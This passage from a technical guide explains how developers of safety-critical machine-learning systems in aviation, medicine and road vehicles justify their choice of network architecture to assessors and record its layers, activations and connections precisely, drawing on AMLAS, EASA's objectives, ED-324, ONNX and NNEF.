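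## What assurance guidance and regulators ask about the choice

Developers have to convince an assessor that they chose a suitable architecture. Safety bodies in aviation, medicine and road transport generally leave the choice to developers, but ask for the reasons behind it, evidence for those reasons and a description of the resulting network. Much of this guidance is advisory or still in draft, so developers also need to know which requests have legal force.

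### Published results and experiments

The Safety Critical Systems Club's 2022 guidance lists the use of "an appropriate algorithm type" as a separate assurance objective, COM3-1. The objective covers the choice between different methods, such as a random forest and a neural network, and between kinds of neural network. The requirements and the application domain should determine the choice, not the developers' familiarity with a method.

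Developers also have to justify their hyperparameters, such as the number of layers, the number of units in each layer, the activation function and the dropout rate (the share of units that training switches off at random). The Club again expects a mix of published results and experiments.

Published results usually come from other people's data, so they may not apply to the project. Experiments can use the project's own data, but they cover only the candidates the team thought of, so comparing five transformers does not show whether the team needed a transformer.

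A structured investigation may take more training runs than developers expect. Four depths, three widths and two activation functions make 24 combinations, and training each with three random seeds takes 72 runs. With only one seed per combination, a network may score best by luck.

COM3-1 also covers how the loss function (the function that training minimises) relates to the intended behaviour. If the loss function penalises a missed runway and a false detection equally, training will not prioritise avoiding misses, even if they are far more dangerous.

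Other objectives in the guidance can affect which design is suitable. Under COM3-4, developers have to record enough information for incident investigators to reconstruct what the algorithm did. The Club remarks that having to cover the last 30 days may lead to a different design than having to cover the last 30 seconds. A camera that takes 30 uncompressed colour images a second, each 224 by 224 pixels, produces about 135 megabytes in 30 seconds and almost 12 terabytes in 30 days. If a network processes each image separately, investigators can reproduce an output from one stored image. For a recurrent network, they also need its stored state or all the earlier inputs.

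COM3-2 asks developers to protect against typical errors, including bit flips, in which a hardware fault changes a stored 0 to a 1 or the reverse. In the usual 32-bit format, flipping one bit can turn a weight of 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10^38. Some networks store each weight as an index into a table of permitted values, so a flipped bit usually selects another ordinary weight. The Club reports that these networks appear more robust to random flips.

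The libraries that developers use to train networks rarely meet safety standards. The Club suggests comparing several algorithms using an existing library, then writing new software only for the chosen one. Writing that software is much easier for a network with a few standard layers than for one with many unusual operations.

### The AMLAS safety argument

COM3-1 does not specify how to fit the reasons into a safety case. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for this called AMLAS, developed at the University of York. AMLAS has six stages: scope, requirements, data, model learning, verification and deployment. Engineers work through them alongside development, and each stage contributes part of the safety argument. The method is mainly for networks that learn from labelled examples before they enter service,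 and it does not focus on large language models.

Developers choose the architecture during the model-learning stage. They train candidate networks and keep a development log of every decision about structure, learning strategy and hyperparameters, with the reasons for each. They then test promising candidates on internal test data. If a candidate fails, they return to training. If several pass, they select the one that best balances the competing requirements.

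AMLAS provides an argument pattern, a template that developers fill in with details of their own product. Its main claim for this stage is that the development of the model is sufficient. Four narrower claims support it:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The selected model meets the safety requirements on the internal test data | Test results |
| The type of model is appropriate for those requirements | Development log |
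| The model parameters are appropriate for those requirements | Development log |
| The development process is appropriate for those requirements | Development log |

The argument for the chosen architecture therefore depends mostly on the development log, even though the developers write the log about their own work. Someone who fills it in after the final test can make almost any choice look reasonable. An assessor should check whether the log includes failed candidates and whether the team wrote down its criteria before it saw the results.

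Paterson and colleagues demonstrate the method on a detector that finds road signs in a car's camera images. They choose YOLO, a family of networks that locates and labels objects in a single pass, because other developers have used it successfully for autonomous driving. The development log records this reason along with YOLO's known problems and benefits.

To save training time, the team may start with a network from an autonomous truck, reasoning that both vehicles encounter similar scenes. The log also records training techniques and the improvement each one brings. If the team uses a new combination of techniques, it has to show that they still work as expected together.

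Training produces many different detectors, several of which meet the safety requirements. Paterson and colleagues suggest choosing one that is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other candidate is at least as good on every measure and better on one. Suppose detector A misses 2% of signs and gives false detections in 5% of images. The figures are 3% and 3% for detector B, and 4% and 6% for detector C. The team can discard C because A and B each beat it on both measures. To choose between A and B, the team has to consider what the vehicle does when the detector misses a stop sign in a single video frame and when it reports one that isn't there.

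This example justifies the choice between trained detectors better than the choice of architecture. It justifies YOLO by its success in similar applications and does not compare it with another type of detector. An assessor applying COM3-1 would probably ask for that comparison. Reusing the truck's network also requires a test on images from the car, since a truck's camera may sit higher and see signs from a different angle.

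AMLAS also requires separate verification data, which the development team does not see until it considers a model ready for release. Its images should include more of the difficult cases than ordinary driving would produce.

### EASA's learning objectives

EASA's 2024 concept paper is more specific about what an applicant has to write down. These are the learning-management objectives that bear most directly on architecture:

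| Objective | What the applicant provides |
|---|---|
| LM-01 | A description of the architecture, including any sub-models, in the planning documents |
| LM-02 | Requirements for the model family, activation functions, explainability, loss function and other training choices |
| LM-04 | Numerical limits on how much worse the network may perform on new data |
| LM-06 | A record of later optimisations, such as removing weights, and their effects |
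| LM-07-SL | Evidence that the model family suits the task and that training is reproducible |
| LM-11 | An analysis of how training reacts to changes in the data, random starting values or settings |
| LM-12 and LM-13 | Tests with noisy, extreme, unfamiliar and adversarial inputs |
| LM-15 | A description of the final model |

EASA lists activation functions in LM-02 but does not recommend one. Applicants could explain, for example, that they chose ReLU because their verification tool supports it.

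LM-01 calls for a description of the model in the plan, but EASA accepts that poor validation results may lead developers to change the settings or even the type of model. LM-15 therefore calls for another description after verification. Late changes can be expensive because developers who revise the network in response to its results on the test data may have to collect a new, independent test set.

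#### Bias and variance

LM-07-SL asks applicants to balance bias and variance when they select a model family. Bias is the error that remains when a model's predictions are averaged over many training runs, each on a different sample of data. Variance is how much the predictions differ between those runs.

Suppose an aircraft is 1,000 metres from a runway. A team trains two types of model five times each, and each trained model estimates the distance:

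| Model family | Five estimates (metres) | Average | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 960, 962, 958, 961, 959 | 960 | 42 |
| Complex | 920, 1,070, 1,010, 950, 1,050 | 1,000 | 80 |

The complex family has no bias here, but the product will contain only one trained model. If the requirement is an error of at most 50 metres, all five simple models pass and two of the complex ones fail. EASA allows applicants to choose a simpler model with more bias if it meets the performance requirements, because simple models are usually easier to train and explain and may generalise better. The nuclear regulators also prefer simple technology.

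LM-08 uses the mean and variance of the selected model's error on the development data. Applicants should state whether they calculate the variance across examples or across training runs, because EASA's wording could mean either.

#### Limits on performance with new data

LM-04 also makes the complexity of the model family relevant. Among the possible methods, EASA gives a bound that uses the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a model family can label in every possible way:

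G < √((d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n)

Here G is the gap between errors in development and errors in operation, d is the VC dimension, n is the number of training examples, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. With 100,000 examples and δ = 1%, the bound is 8.7 percentage points for d = 100 and 55 points for d = 10,000.

EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks, so it also accepts bounds from a large, separate test set. Because an applicant can meet LM-04 this way with a network of any size, the objective favours small architectures less than the formula suggests.

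EASA largely lets applicants choose how to meet these objectives. Werner and colleagues note that it does not specify tools or processes, and they propose some of their own. Applicants can therefore tailor the evidence to their network, but they may reach different conclusions about what evidence is enough.

### Which aviation requirements have legal force

EASA's concept paper is advisory, but EASA can base special conditions on the paper's objectives. Special conditions set requirements for a particular product when the ordinary certification rules do not cover a new technology. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA has already used this approach for several applications. An applicant may therefore have to justify its choice of model family to get a product approved, even though doing so is optional under the general guidance.

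The UK CAA's *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* draws on EASA's framework because the existing specifications for small aeroplanes do not adequately cover machine learning.

#### EASA's proposed rules

EASA published a proposal for permanent rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, and EASA intends them to meet the requirements of the EU AI Act. EASA's terms of reference for this rulemaking, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base it on Issue 02 of the concept paper, so applicants who already work to the LM objectives have a useful starting point.

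The proposal sets out a general framework but does not connect it to the rules for each part of aviation. EASA explained in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that a second proposal will do that. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) gave 2026 as the planned year for the second proposal.

In a paper for a conference in September 2026, EASA still described NPA 2025-07 as a proposal and did not mention a second NPA among its recent publications. It listed Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and more advanced automation and was open for comment until 12 August 2026. Applicants should not treat either proposal as a rule in force.

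#### The joint industry standard

EUROCAE and SAE International, an engineering standards body, are writing a standard (ED-324 in EUROCAE's numbering, ARP6983 in SAE's) that European and American authorities could both accept. Consultation on the draft opened in August 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). At that time, the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025).

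That month, EUROCAE's annual report (2026) still listed ED-324 as under development. In early December, EUROCAE's target for publication was 31 December 2026, and the working group planned to meet again on 7 December. A separate report on use cases, which may help developers apply the standard, is due in June 2027. Publication has already slipped by half a year, so it would be risky for a project to make its schedule depend on the new date.

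Aviation engineers assign equipment a design assurance level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect the standard's first edition to cover only levels C and D, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for A and B. EASA also initially excludes machine-learning components that contain level A or B items.

The planned standard covers designing, training and verifying the model, then implementing it in software or hardware. Developers have to show that implementation preserves the trained model's performance. Checking the items separately cannot show this, so they have to do it after integrating the model into the wider system or software.

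#### The American approach

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) works from individual applications. When existing methods are inadequate, it uses "issue papers" to agree with an applicant on how to show compliance. The agreement for Collins Aerospace's cruising-altitude function, for example, covers several types of equipment approval. Being only one component of a larger product did not reduce the assurance required of the neural network.

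The FAA has criticised the draft standard for concentrating on development processes instead of the finished model. It wants evidence about six characteristics:

- precision, or how closely outputs match the expected ones
- behaviour inside and outside the operating domain
- expected error in predictions
- statistical confidence in the outputs
- sensitivity to small changes in the input
- completeness of the data across the permitted inputs

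None of these characteristics refers to a specific type of layer, but the choice of layers affects how well an applicant can establish some of them, especially sensitivity. The FAA is right to require evidence about the finished model, because the same architecture can behave very differently depending on how it is trained. EASA's questions are still useful before training, when developers can easily replace a design that would be hard to test or verify.

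### Medical devices, road vehicles and the EU AI Act

Annex IV of the EU AI Act lists the technical documentation that providers must prepare for a high-risk AI system. They have to explain the general logic of the algorithms, their main design choices and the reasons and assumptions behind them, and any trade-offs they made to meet the Act's requirements. If they used a pre-trained system, they also have to explain how they used, integrated or modified it.

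The Annex also calls for a description of the "system architecture", meaning how the software components fit together. A diagram showing a camera, a neural network and a display could meet this requirement without naming any of the network's layers. The layers matter more for the explanation of the algorithms and design choices, so one system diagram may not cover both.

These are legal requirements, but they do not yet apply to high-risk systems. IntuitionLabs' *EMA AI Observatory 2025 medicines regulation* gives the latest application dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as safety components in electricity supply, and 2 August 2028 for products regulated under Annex I.

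As adopted in 2024, the Act applied its documentation rules directly to medical devices that count as high-risk, but not to aircraft or road vehicles. For those two sectors, the European Commission has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes sector rules. EASA's rulemaking is part of this process.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices in January 2025. It recommends that manufacturers describe each model's inputs, outputs, architecture, features, loss functions and parameters in their applications, and explain how they trained it. For a pre-trained model, the FDA asks which dataset the original developer used and how the manufacturer obtained the model. A manufacturer may be unable to identify the dataset if its supplier keeps the training data secret.

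Manufacturers should check for a final version before relying on the draft's wording. Final FDA guidance would still consist of recommendations, but a manufacturer that departs from them may have to explain why its evidence is adequate.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It addresses the selection of AI technologies and architectural and development measures, and connects them to safety requirements and the assurance argument. These measures can include monitors and redundant components around the network. The specification is voluntary unless a contract or regulation requires it.

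The table compares the main documents as of early December 2026:

| Document | What it covers about architecture | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Critical Systems Club, COM3-1 | Reasons for the algorithm type and hyperparameters, from publications and experiments | Advisory |
| AMLAS | An argument that the type of model is appropriate, with a development log | Advisory |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Planned architecture, requirements for the model family and a final description | Advisory, unless a special condition applies it to a product |
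| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Further AI techniques and advanced automation | Draft |
| NPA 2025-07 | General specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation | Draft |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Design, training, verification and implementation of the model | Draft |
| EU AI Act, Annex IV | Logic of the algorithms, design choices, reasons and trade-offs | Binding law, with later dates for high-risk systems |
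| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices | Architecture, features, loss functions, parameters and training | January 2025 draft; advisory even when final |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Selection of AI technology and of architectural and development measures | Published, voluntary |

A company that sells in several sectors can reuse much of its explanation for choosing an architecture, but it still has to check the requirements for each product. For example, a good reason for choosing a convolutional network does not replace the pre-training information that the FDA recommends.

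### An example: choosing a runway detector

Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists visual landing and runway incursion detection among the uses of AI in aviation. The following example and all its figures are invented. A team wants to build a detector that marks the four corners of a runway in a camera image and warns the pilots if the aircraft is not lined up with the runway. The pilots still look outside and fly the aircraft, and the safety assessment assigns level C to the function.

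The operating domain covers daylight approaches in four conditions: clear weather, haze, low sun and a wet runway. Before training, the team sets two firm requirements. The detector must miss no more than 5% of runways in any of the four conditions, with 99% confidence overall, and it must produce each answer within 50 milliseconds. Among the candidates that meet both requirements, the team will choose the one it can analyse best.

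It compares a conventional edge-detection program, a small convolutional network and a pre-trained vision transformer on the internal test data:

| Criterion | Edge detection | Small convolutional network | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned parameters | 0 | 1.2 million | 86 million |
| Missed runways in the worst condition | 11% | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| Range of that figure over five training runs | – | 1.7–2.2% | 1.3–2.0% |
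| Slowest measured time | 9 ms | 21 ms | 44 ms |
| Images for which the verifier finished, out of 200 | – | 171 | 0 |

The verifier had one hour for each of the 200 images to determine whether a small change in brightness could move a detected corner by more than four pixels. With the convolutional network, it finished 171 images and found a possible error this large in six of them. The team added similar images to the training data and repeated the training and all the tests. The table shows the results after this retraining, when the verifier found no such error in the images it finished.

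The justification in the development log could read:

> The project selects the small convolutional network because published studies support convolution for locating objects in images and the network met both requirements on the project's own data. Edge detection was easier to analyse but missed 11% of runways in low sun. The vision transformer missed fewer runways than the selected network, but the project rejects it because the verifier could not finish a check on any of the 200 images and the supplier does not disclose the pre-training data. The project will repeat the comparison if the operating domain changes.

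The log should also include the earlier network with the six errors, as well as the scripts and results from all five training runs. The team used a vision transformer in its previous product but rightly does not count this familiarity as a reason to use one again.

An assessor could still object to the choice because the transformer misses five fewer runways in every 1,000 images. The verification results cover only small brightness changes in 171 images, so they do not show that the convolutional network will make fewer dangerous errors overall. If the safety assessment shows that the product is acceptably safe with a 5% miss rate, the team can give up some accuracy for a network it can analyse better. But if a miss rate of 1.9% would already be dangerous, the 5% requirement is wrong and the team has to correct it before choosing.

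After making its choice, the team tests the selected network on verification data that it has not used before. The data contain one image from each of 5,000 separate approaches in each condition, so that the tests are independent. The highest miss rate is 2.1%, in low sun. With the 1% chance of error divided equally between the four conditions, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of

√(ln(4/0.01) / (2 × 5,000)) = 2.4 percentage points

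The upper limit is therefore about 4.5%, which meets the requirement if the tested approaches represent those in service.

The same justification would not be enough for a detector that lands the aircraft automatically. A failure could be much more serious, so the detector might have to meet level A or B, which neither EASA's initial guidance nor the first edition of ED-324 is due to cover. The team would also have to reconsider its choice of architecture if it added night approaches. The convolutional network might miss too many runways in the dark, and if only the transformer met the requirement, the team would need to add stronger monitoring around it or exclude night from the operating domain.

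## Recording layers, activations and connections

An assessor needs to know exactly which network was chosen to judge the reasons for choosing it. An architecture record states the layers, activation functions and connections precisely enough for someone else to rebuild the network and check it.

Programmers use the record to rebuild the network for the product's hardware. They need every operation with its settings, the shape of every array, and the route that values take between operations. Testers compare the deployed network with the trained one, so they also need the number formats, the parameter file and the largest difference they may accept. Analysts need to check whether their tools support each operation, which can depend on the operation's version. Engineers who want to change the compiler or the training data years later need to work out which evidence still holds, and it helps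 them to know why the original team chose this design and rejected others.

| Field | What it contains | An error it can prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Meaning, units, order, permitted range and scaling | Speed arrives in knots instead of metres per second |
| Layers | Order of the layers and shape of each array | Software reads an image's colours in the wrong order |
| Operators | Exact name and version, with every setting | Padding goes on the wrong side |
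| Activations | Formula, including any approximation | An approximate function replaces the exact one |
| Connections | Start and end of each skip or recurrent connection, and how values combine | ReLU comes before an addition instead of after it |
| Initial state | Stored values before the first input, and when the software resets them | Values from the previous flight affect this one |
| Number formats | Type, rounding and order of operations | A shorter format loses too much precision |
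| Parameters | File, version and checksum | The product runs with weights from an earlier training run |
| Outputs | Meaning, units, scaling and limits | Other software treats a raw score as a probability |
| Alternatives | Rejected designs and the reasons | A later team returns to a design that failed |

A helicopter shows why the first field needs so much detail. Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026), in *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, describe a network that estimates a helicopter's weight at take-off from 14 flight measurements, because no onboard sensor can weigh it. The software first scales each measurement P to a number between 0 and 1:

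P′ = (P − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

If speeds from 0 to 90 metres per second are scaled to between 0 and 1, a speed of 45 becomes 0.5. The same speed in knots is 87.5, which becomes 0.97. Both numbers are within the permitted range, so a range check would not detect the wrong unit.

The output needs the reverse step, which converts a number between 0 and 1 to a weight between the helicopter's empty weight and its maximum take-off weight. If someone raises the empty weight in this formula by 200 kg without retraining the network, an output of 0.5 will convert to a weight 100 kg higher than before.

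### Why a diagram is not enough

Engineers often document a network with a diagram of boxes and arrows, sometimes labelled with the size of each array. Two networks can match the same diagram and still compute different functions.

Padding, the extra rows and columns that software adds around an image before a convolution, is a common cause. For an image n pixels wide, a filter k pixels wide, a stride of s and p columns of padding in total, the output has a width of

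⌊(n + p − k) / s⌋ + 1

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. A 3×3 filter with a stride of 2 turns a 224×224 image into 112×112 numbers if the software adds one row or column on every side (p = 2). It also does so if the software adds them only at the bottom and right (p = 1). The values differ, because the filter starts one pixel further along.

For example, suppose a layer applies a filter with weights 1, 2, 1 and a stride of 2 to the row 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6. With a zero added to each end of the row, the outputs are 4, 12 and 20. With a zero added only on the right, they are 8, 16 and 17.

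Each further layer of this kind adds a larger shift, because one step in a smaller array covers more of the original image. After five such layers, the total shift is 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 pixels. If a developer trained the runway detector with padding on every side and the product padded only the bottom and right, the detected corners could be 31 pixels out of place both horizontally and vertically. Every array would still have the right size, so the software would run without an error message.

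Popular training programs pad the input to max-pooling differently. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (Gauffriau, De Albuquerque Silva and Pagetti, 2023) gives an example in which Keras's "same" option adds a row at the bottom and a column on the right, whereas PyTorch always adds equal amounts on opposite sides. The only valid conversion is to add a separate padding layer before the pooling. That layer should pad with the lowest number the format can hold, because max-pooling would select a zero over negative values.

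Names of activation functions can be ambiguous too. For GELU, the smooth function z·Φ(z), many programs offer a faster approximation:

GELU(z) ≈ 0.5z · (1 + tanh(√(2/π) · (z + 0.044715z³)))

At z = 2.5, the exact value is 2.4845 and the approximation gives 2.4849. The gap is never much above 0.0005 and rarely affects accuracy, but it is thousands of times larger than the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic. A tester who expects identical outputs would therefore report a fault. Another approximation, z / (1 + e^(−1.702z)), gives 2.465.

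Normalisation layers contain a constant that is easy to overlook. Batch normalisation computes

y = γ · (x − μ) / √(v + ε) + β

where training sets γ and β, μ and v are a mean and variance stored during training, and ε prevents division by zero. The default for ε is 0.00001 in PyTorch and 0.001 in Keras. If v is 1, the choice changes the normalised value by about 0.05%. If v is 0.001, the larger constant makes it 29% smaller.

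The name "LSTM" does not identify a single design. The usual version controls its stored values with sigmoid gates, but Valot and Mechouche's team replaced the sigmoid with a clamp, which sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. When a gate's weighted sum is 0, the sigmoid gives 0.5 and the gate keeps half of the stored value, whereas the clamp gives 0 and the gate erases it. The team did this to avoid computing exponentials and to keep intermediate values within known limits. The team warns that the change can reduce accuracy and that the network may need further training.

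The weight estimator also sets its stored values to zero before each estimate, so the result depends only on the 25 sets of readings in the current window. If the software kept the values from the previous take-off, the same readings could give a different weight.

For a skip connection, the record should state whether the activation function comes before or after the addition. If the block's input is 3 and its layer produces −2, applying ReLU after the addition gives ReLU(3 − 2) = 1, while applying it before gives 3 + ReLU(−2) = 3. In a diagram, the arrow from the input to the plus sign looks much the same in both cases.

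### The ONNX and NNEF formats

A machine-readable file records these details more reliably than a written description. The most widely used exchange format is ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange). An ONNX file contains a graph of operators, such as convolution or ReLU, along with their settings, connections and trained parameters.

ONNX groups its operators into numbered sets, and each file identifies the sets it uses. Jajal, Kocinare and colleagues (2023), in *Interoperability in Deep Learning*, counted 18 sets, with 149 added operators and 217 updates to existing ones, so an operator's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) counts 193 ONNX operators, but the CAISAR verification platform handled only a subset of operator set 13, so an analyst needs the exact list of operators before promising a proof.

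An ONNX file may not contain the model's weights. In an example from mmapped.blog's *ONNX introduction*, the weights are in a separate file, and the main file holds only their location, offset and length. Replacing those weights would not change the main file's checksum, so the record needs a checksum for each file. The ONNX project warns that loading a file does not automatically run the format's checker, and that the parser accepts fields it does not recognise. Developers should therefore run the checker as a separate step.

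ONNX does not give all its operators an exact mathematical meaning. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) had to work around this in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, which defines a new version of VNN-LIB, the language in which engineers state properties for verifiers. They leave the meaning of the network to a separate definition, which someone has to supply for each ONNX version. The record of a verification result should therefore state the versions of both ONNX and VNN-LIB, which people sometimes omit. Roy and colleagues also warn that, to verify properties involving several networks, engineers have often merged the networks into one file, so the file they verified was not the one they deployed.

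Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025) point out in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* that ONNX records the type of each number but not always what happens when a result is too large for that type. For example, a signed 8-bit integer can hold values from −128 to 127, so adding 1 to 127 might give −128 on one processor and 127 on another.

NNEF (Neural Network Exchange Format), from the industry consortium Khronos, is easier for people to read. A text file lists the operations one by one, and separate files hold the parameters. The core of the example network would look roughly like this:

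    h = linear(x, W1, b1);
    a = relu(h);
    y = linear(a, W2, b2);

Each activation function has its own line, and a convolution has separate padding values for the top, bottom, left and right. Gauffriau and colleagues prefer NNEF to ONNX because NNEF has a more formal specification and a reviewer can compare the text with the program code. They had to add a formal rule for when each operation may start, which matters if a project divides a network between several processors.

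They also acknowledge NNEF's main weakness, a small community with few tools. ONNX is the practical choice for most projects, as long as the record supplies the details ONNX leaves unspecified.

#### A restricted ONNX for safety-critical products

A working group called Safe ONNX, or SONNX, has been developing a profile of ONNX for safety-critical systems since 2024. A profile is a restricted version of a standard, and this one has fewer operators and exact definitions. Critical Software's *Dependable AI* lists Airbus, Thales and the French research organisations ONERA and CEA among the participants. Roy and colleagues noted in May 2026 that the group had not announced a release date.

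*Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* presents some of the group's results. For each operator, it gives a description in words, a mathematical definition and worked examples. Computer-checked proofs show that a program matches the definition, and a tool converts that program to C code. According to Critical Software, engineers can use such code as a trusted reference for testing faster implementations. So far the work covers only a subset of operators, and its example of a complete network is a logistic regression, which is much simpler than what most products need.

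In their 2026 paper, Valot and colleagues doubt that the profile will suit real products. They object that its strict definitions rule out hardware-specific optimisations and make networks much slower. They also call it a separate format that few developers use, although Jenn, in *SONNX*, describes the aim as meeting industrial needs without diverging from the ONNX standard. The criticism deserves attention because Valot also co-wrote a paper on SONNX.

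### Errors introduced by conversion

Exporting a network to ONNX can introduce errors, because a converter has to replace the training program's operations with ONNX operators. For example, one PyTorch operation that finds the largest value in each row becomes two ONNX operators.

Jajal and colleagues analysed 200 resolved problem reports about the PyTorch and TensorFlow converters. About 74% of the problems arose during this replacement step. In 56% of the reports the converter crashed, which made the problem obvious. In another 33% it produced a valid file that computed the wrong function.

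These are shares of reported problems, so they do not show how often conversion fails. To find out, the researchers converted thousands of networks and compared the outputs before and after:

| Networks | Number tested | Outputs differed |
|---|---|---|
| Published by developers | 1,605 | 20 (1%) |
| Generated by a program | 3,544 | 320 (9%) |

The count includes any difference of 10^−7 or more, about one rounding step for a 32-bit floating-point number near 1, so some of the differences may be harmless.

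The generated networks contained more unusual combinations of operators. No single operator explained their errors, but the networks that failed shared certain sequences of operators. Established architectures have a practical advantage here, since other developers have probably already converted the same sequences. The size of an ONNX update correlated only weakly with the number of reported failures (0.34), so staying with an old version gives little protection. Comparing outputs after every conversion is safer, and the record should name the converter version.

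### The model description in ARP6983/ED-324

The draft aviation standard ARP6983/ED-324 places a document called the machine learning model description between training and implementation. The description contains the network's operations, connections and parameters, but leaves out details that only affect training, such as the loss function and learning rate. Programmers implement the network from this description, and their implementation has to preserve the behaviour that the developers verified after training.

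The standard leaves open how exact the description must be. In their 2025 paper, Valot and colleagues propose four levels, each of which adds to the one before:

| Level | What the description fixes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| SL0 | Mathematical formulas | h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) |
| SL1 | Number formats, and results outside their range | 32-bit floating point |
| SL2 | Order of every operation, and approximations of functions | Add x1 and x2, then subtract 1 |
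| SL3 | Use of the hardware, including rounding | Round to the nearest value after each addition |

The order of operations affects the output even for the example network. At (0.6, 0.7), only the second hidden unit is active and the output should be 0.3. In 32-bit arithmetic, the network gives 0.29999995 if it adds the bias last and 0.30000001 if it adds the bias first.

#### How much difference is acceptable

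The deployed network does not always have to match the trained one exactly, because a small difference in output is harmless in most products. Suppose the trained network has an average error of 0.053 and the requirement allows 0.07. If the deployed network's output never differs from the trained network's by more than 0.017, its average error cannot exceed 0.07.

The 2025 paper calculates such a margin for each accuracy requirement of an earlier version of the helicopter weight estimator. The smallest margin was 0.008. The team then ran the network in several number formats on 4,288 recorded samples and measured how far its output moved from that of the trained network:

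| Number format | Largest difference | Within the margin of 0.008? |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point (FP16) | 0.003 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point (BF16) | 0.02 | No |
| 16-bit integer | 0.0004 | Yes |
| 14-bit integer | 0.002 | Yes |
| 12-bit integer | 0.02 | No |
| 10-bit integer | 0.03 | No |

Storing the network's parameters in 16 bits halves the memory they need, but FP16 keeps 11 bits of precision and BF16 only eight. An entry of "16-bit floating point" would therefore not be enough to tell whether this network meets its requirements.

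With this method, the programmers need only the description, the margin and some of the trained network's outputs, not the correct answers or the accuracy requirements. But a larger difference could occur on an input outside the sample, and the paper leaves a proof for all inputs to future research.

#### Matching every bit

The team required the newer weight estimator's outputs to be identical to those of the trained network. It tested nine combinations of processor, compiler and number format, and eight met this requirement on every test input.

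The compiler in the failed build used fused multiply-add, an instruction that multiplies two numbers and adds a third but rounds only once. With three significant digits, 1.23 × 4.56 is 5.61 after rounding, and subtracting 5.60 leaves 0.01. The fused instruction subtracts 5.60 from the unrounded product, 5.6088, and gives 0.0088. When the team switched off this instruction, the same compiler produced a build that matched exactly. The compiler's name and settings therefore belong in the record.

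The trained network's average error was 1.9% of the maximum take-off weight, within the 3% limit. Because the deployed network gives exactly the same outputs, the team did not have to measure its accuracy again.

The team stores the parameters in a separate file with a checksum, which the computer verifies each time it starts. Engineers can then retrain the network without changing the program code. This works only if the new parameters stay within stated limits, since larger weights could produce values that the number format cannot hold.

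### Model cards and machine-readable records

Many developers publish a model card with their network. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed these short documents in 2019, mainly to inform people who might use or be affected by a model. A model card covers the intended use, the training and test data, accuracy for different groups or conditions, and known limitations.

A model card may name the type of network, but it rarely gives the details needed to rebuild it, such as the padding or the constants in the normalisation layers. An architecture record is little help to a pilot who wants to know when to distrust an output. A safety-critical product needs both kinds of information, and a shared version number makes it harder to pair a new network with an old card by mistake.

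Software can check parts of an architecture record. *SafetyNet Manifest*, from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), defines a file format for the Safety Net design, which combines neural networks with correction tables. It lists 17 rules, including that every file named in the manifest must exist, all networks and tables must use the same number format, and their versions must be compatible.

Other rules require each permitted input to belong to exactly one part of the system. This is useful for a product such as ACAS Xu, which chooses between 45 networks. If the record assigned times below 5 seconds to one network and times above 5 seconds to another, no network would cover an input of exactly 5 seconds. DLR notes that projects need a custom program to check some of the rules, because an ordinary format check cannot compare several files.

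### What can be traced

Even with a complete architecture record, reviewers cannot trace requirements into a neural network as they can with conventional code. SAE International and EUROCAE acknowledge that the detailed design a machine learns "is not directly traceable to functional needs".

*Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018) called it impossible to interpret a particular neuron's role. Researchers have since made progress on this, but a neuron with a clear role may still not correspond to a requirement. In the example network, h1 measures how far x1 exceeds x2, and h2 measures how far x1 + x2 exceeds 1, but the earlier requirement that y must be 1 whenever x1 is 1 corresponds to neither unit.

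Aravantinos and Diehl give the more general reason that engineers tend to use neural networks for tasks nobody has managed to divide into smaller requirements.

One proposal is to trace the engineers' decisions. For the data, this means adding a list of situations between the requirement and the training examples. The requirement "Recognise obstacles in urban traffic" is too broad to justify any particular image, but a list that includes roundabouts and one-way streets lets reviewers see which situations have too few images. The list is too coarse if nearly all images fall into one category, and it may be too fine if many categories contain hardly any.

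Developers trace each version of the network's architecture and training settings to the previous version and to a measurement that shows an improvement. They have to choose a measure that suits the task. For instance, it could allow a car to be mistaken for a pedestrian but not the reverse.

Like the AMLAS development log, this method depends on honesty: Aravantinos and Diehl admit that a developer could hide the failed attempts and present the last version as the first. A reviewer, whose comments they published with the paper, also objected that tracing data to requirements gives no confidence that the trained network meets them. The objection is correct, so requirements also need direct links to tests and proofs. A project can maintain these links:

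| Item | Trace it to |
|---|---|
| Safety requirement | The tests and proofs that check it |
| Part of the operating domain | The training and test data that cover it |
| Parameter file | The data version, training settings and random seed |
| Function in the program code | The operator it implements |
| Version of the network | The previous version, the reason for the change and the measured effect |

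### A record for the example network

The record below describes the network y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1). Its purpose, file names and development history are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identity | Tank comparison network, version 3, replaces version 2 |
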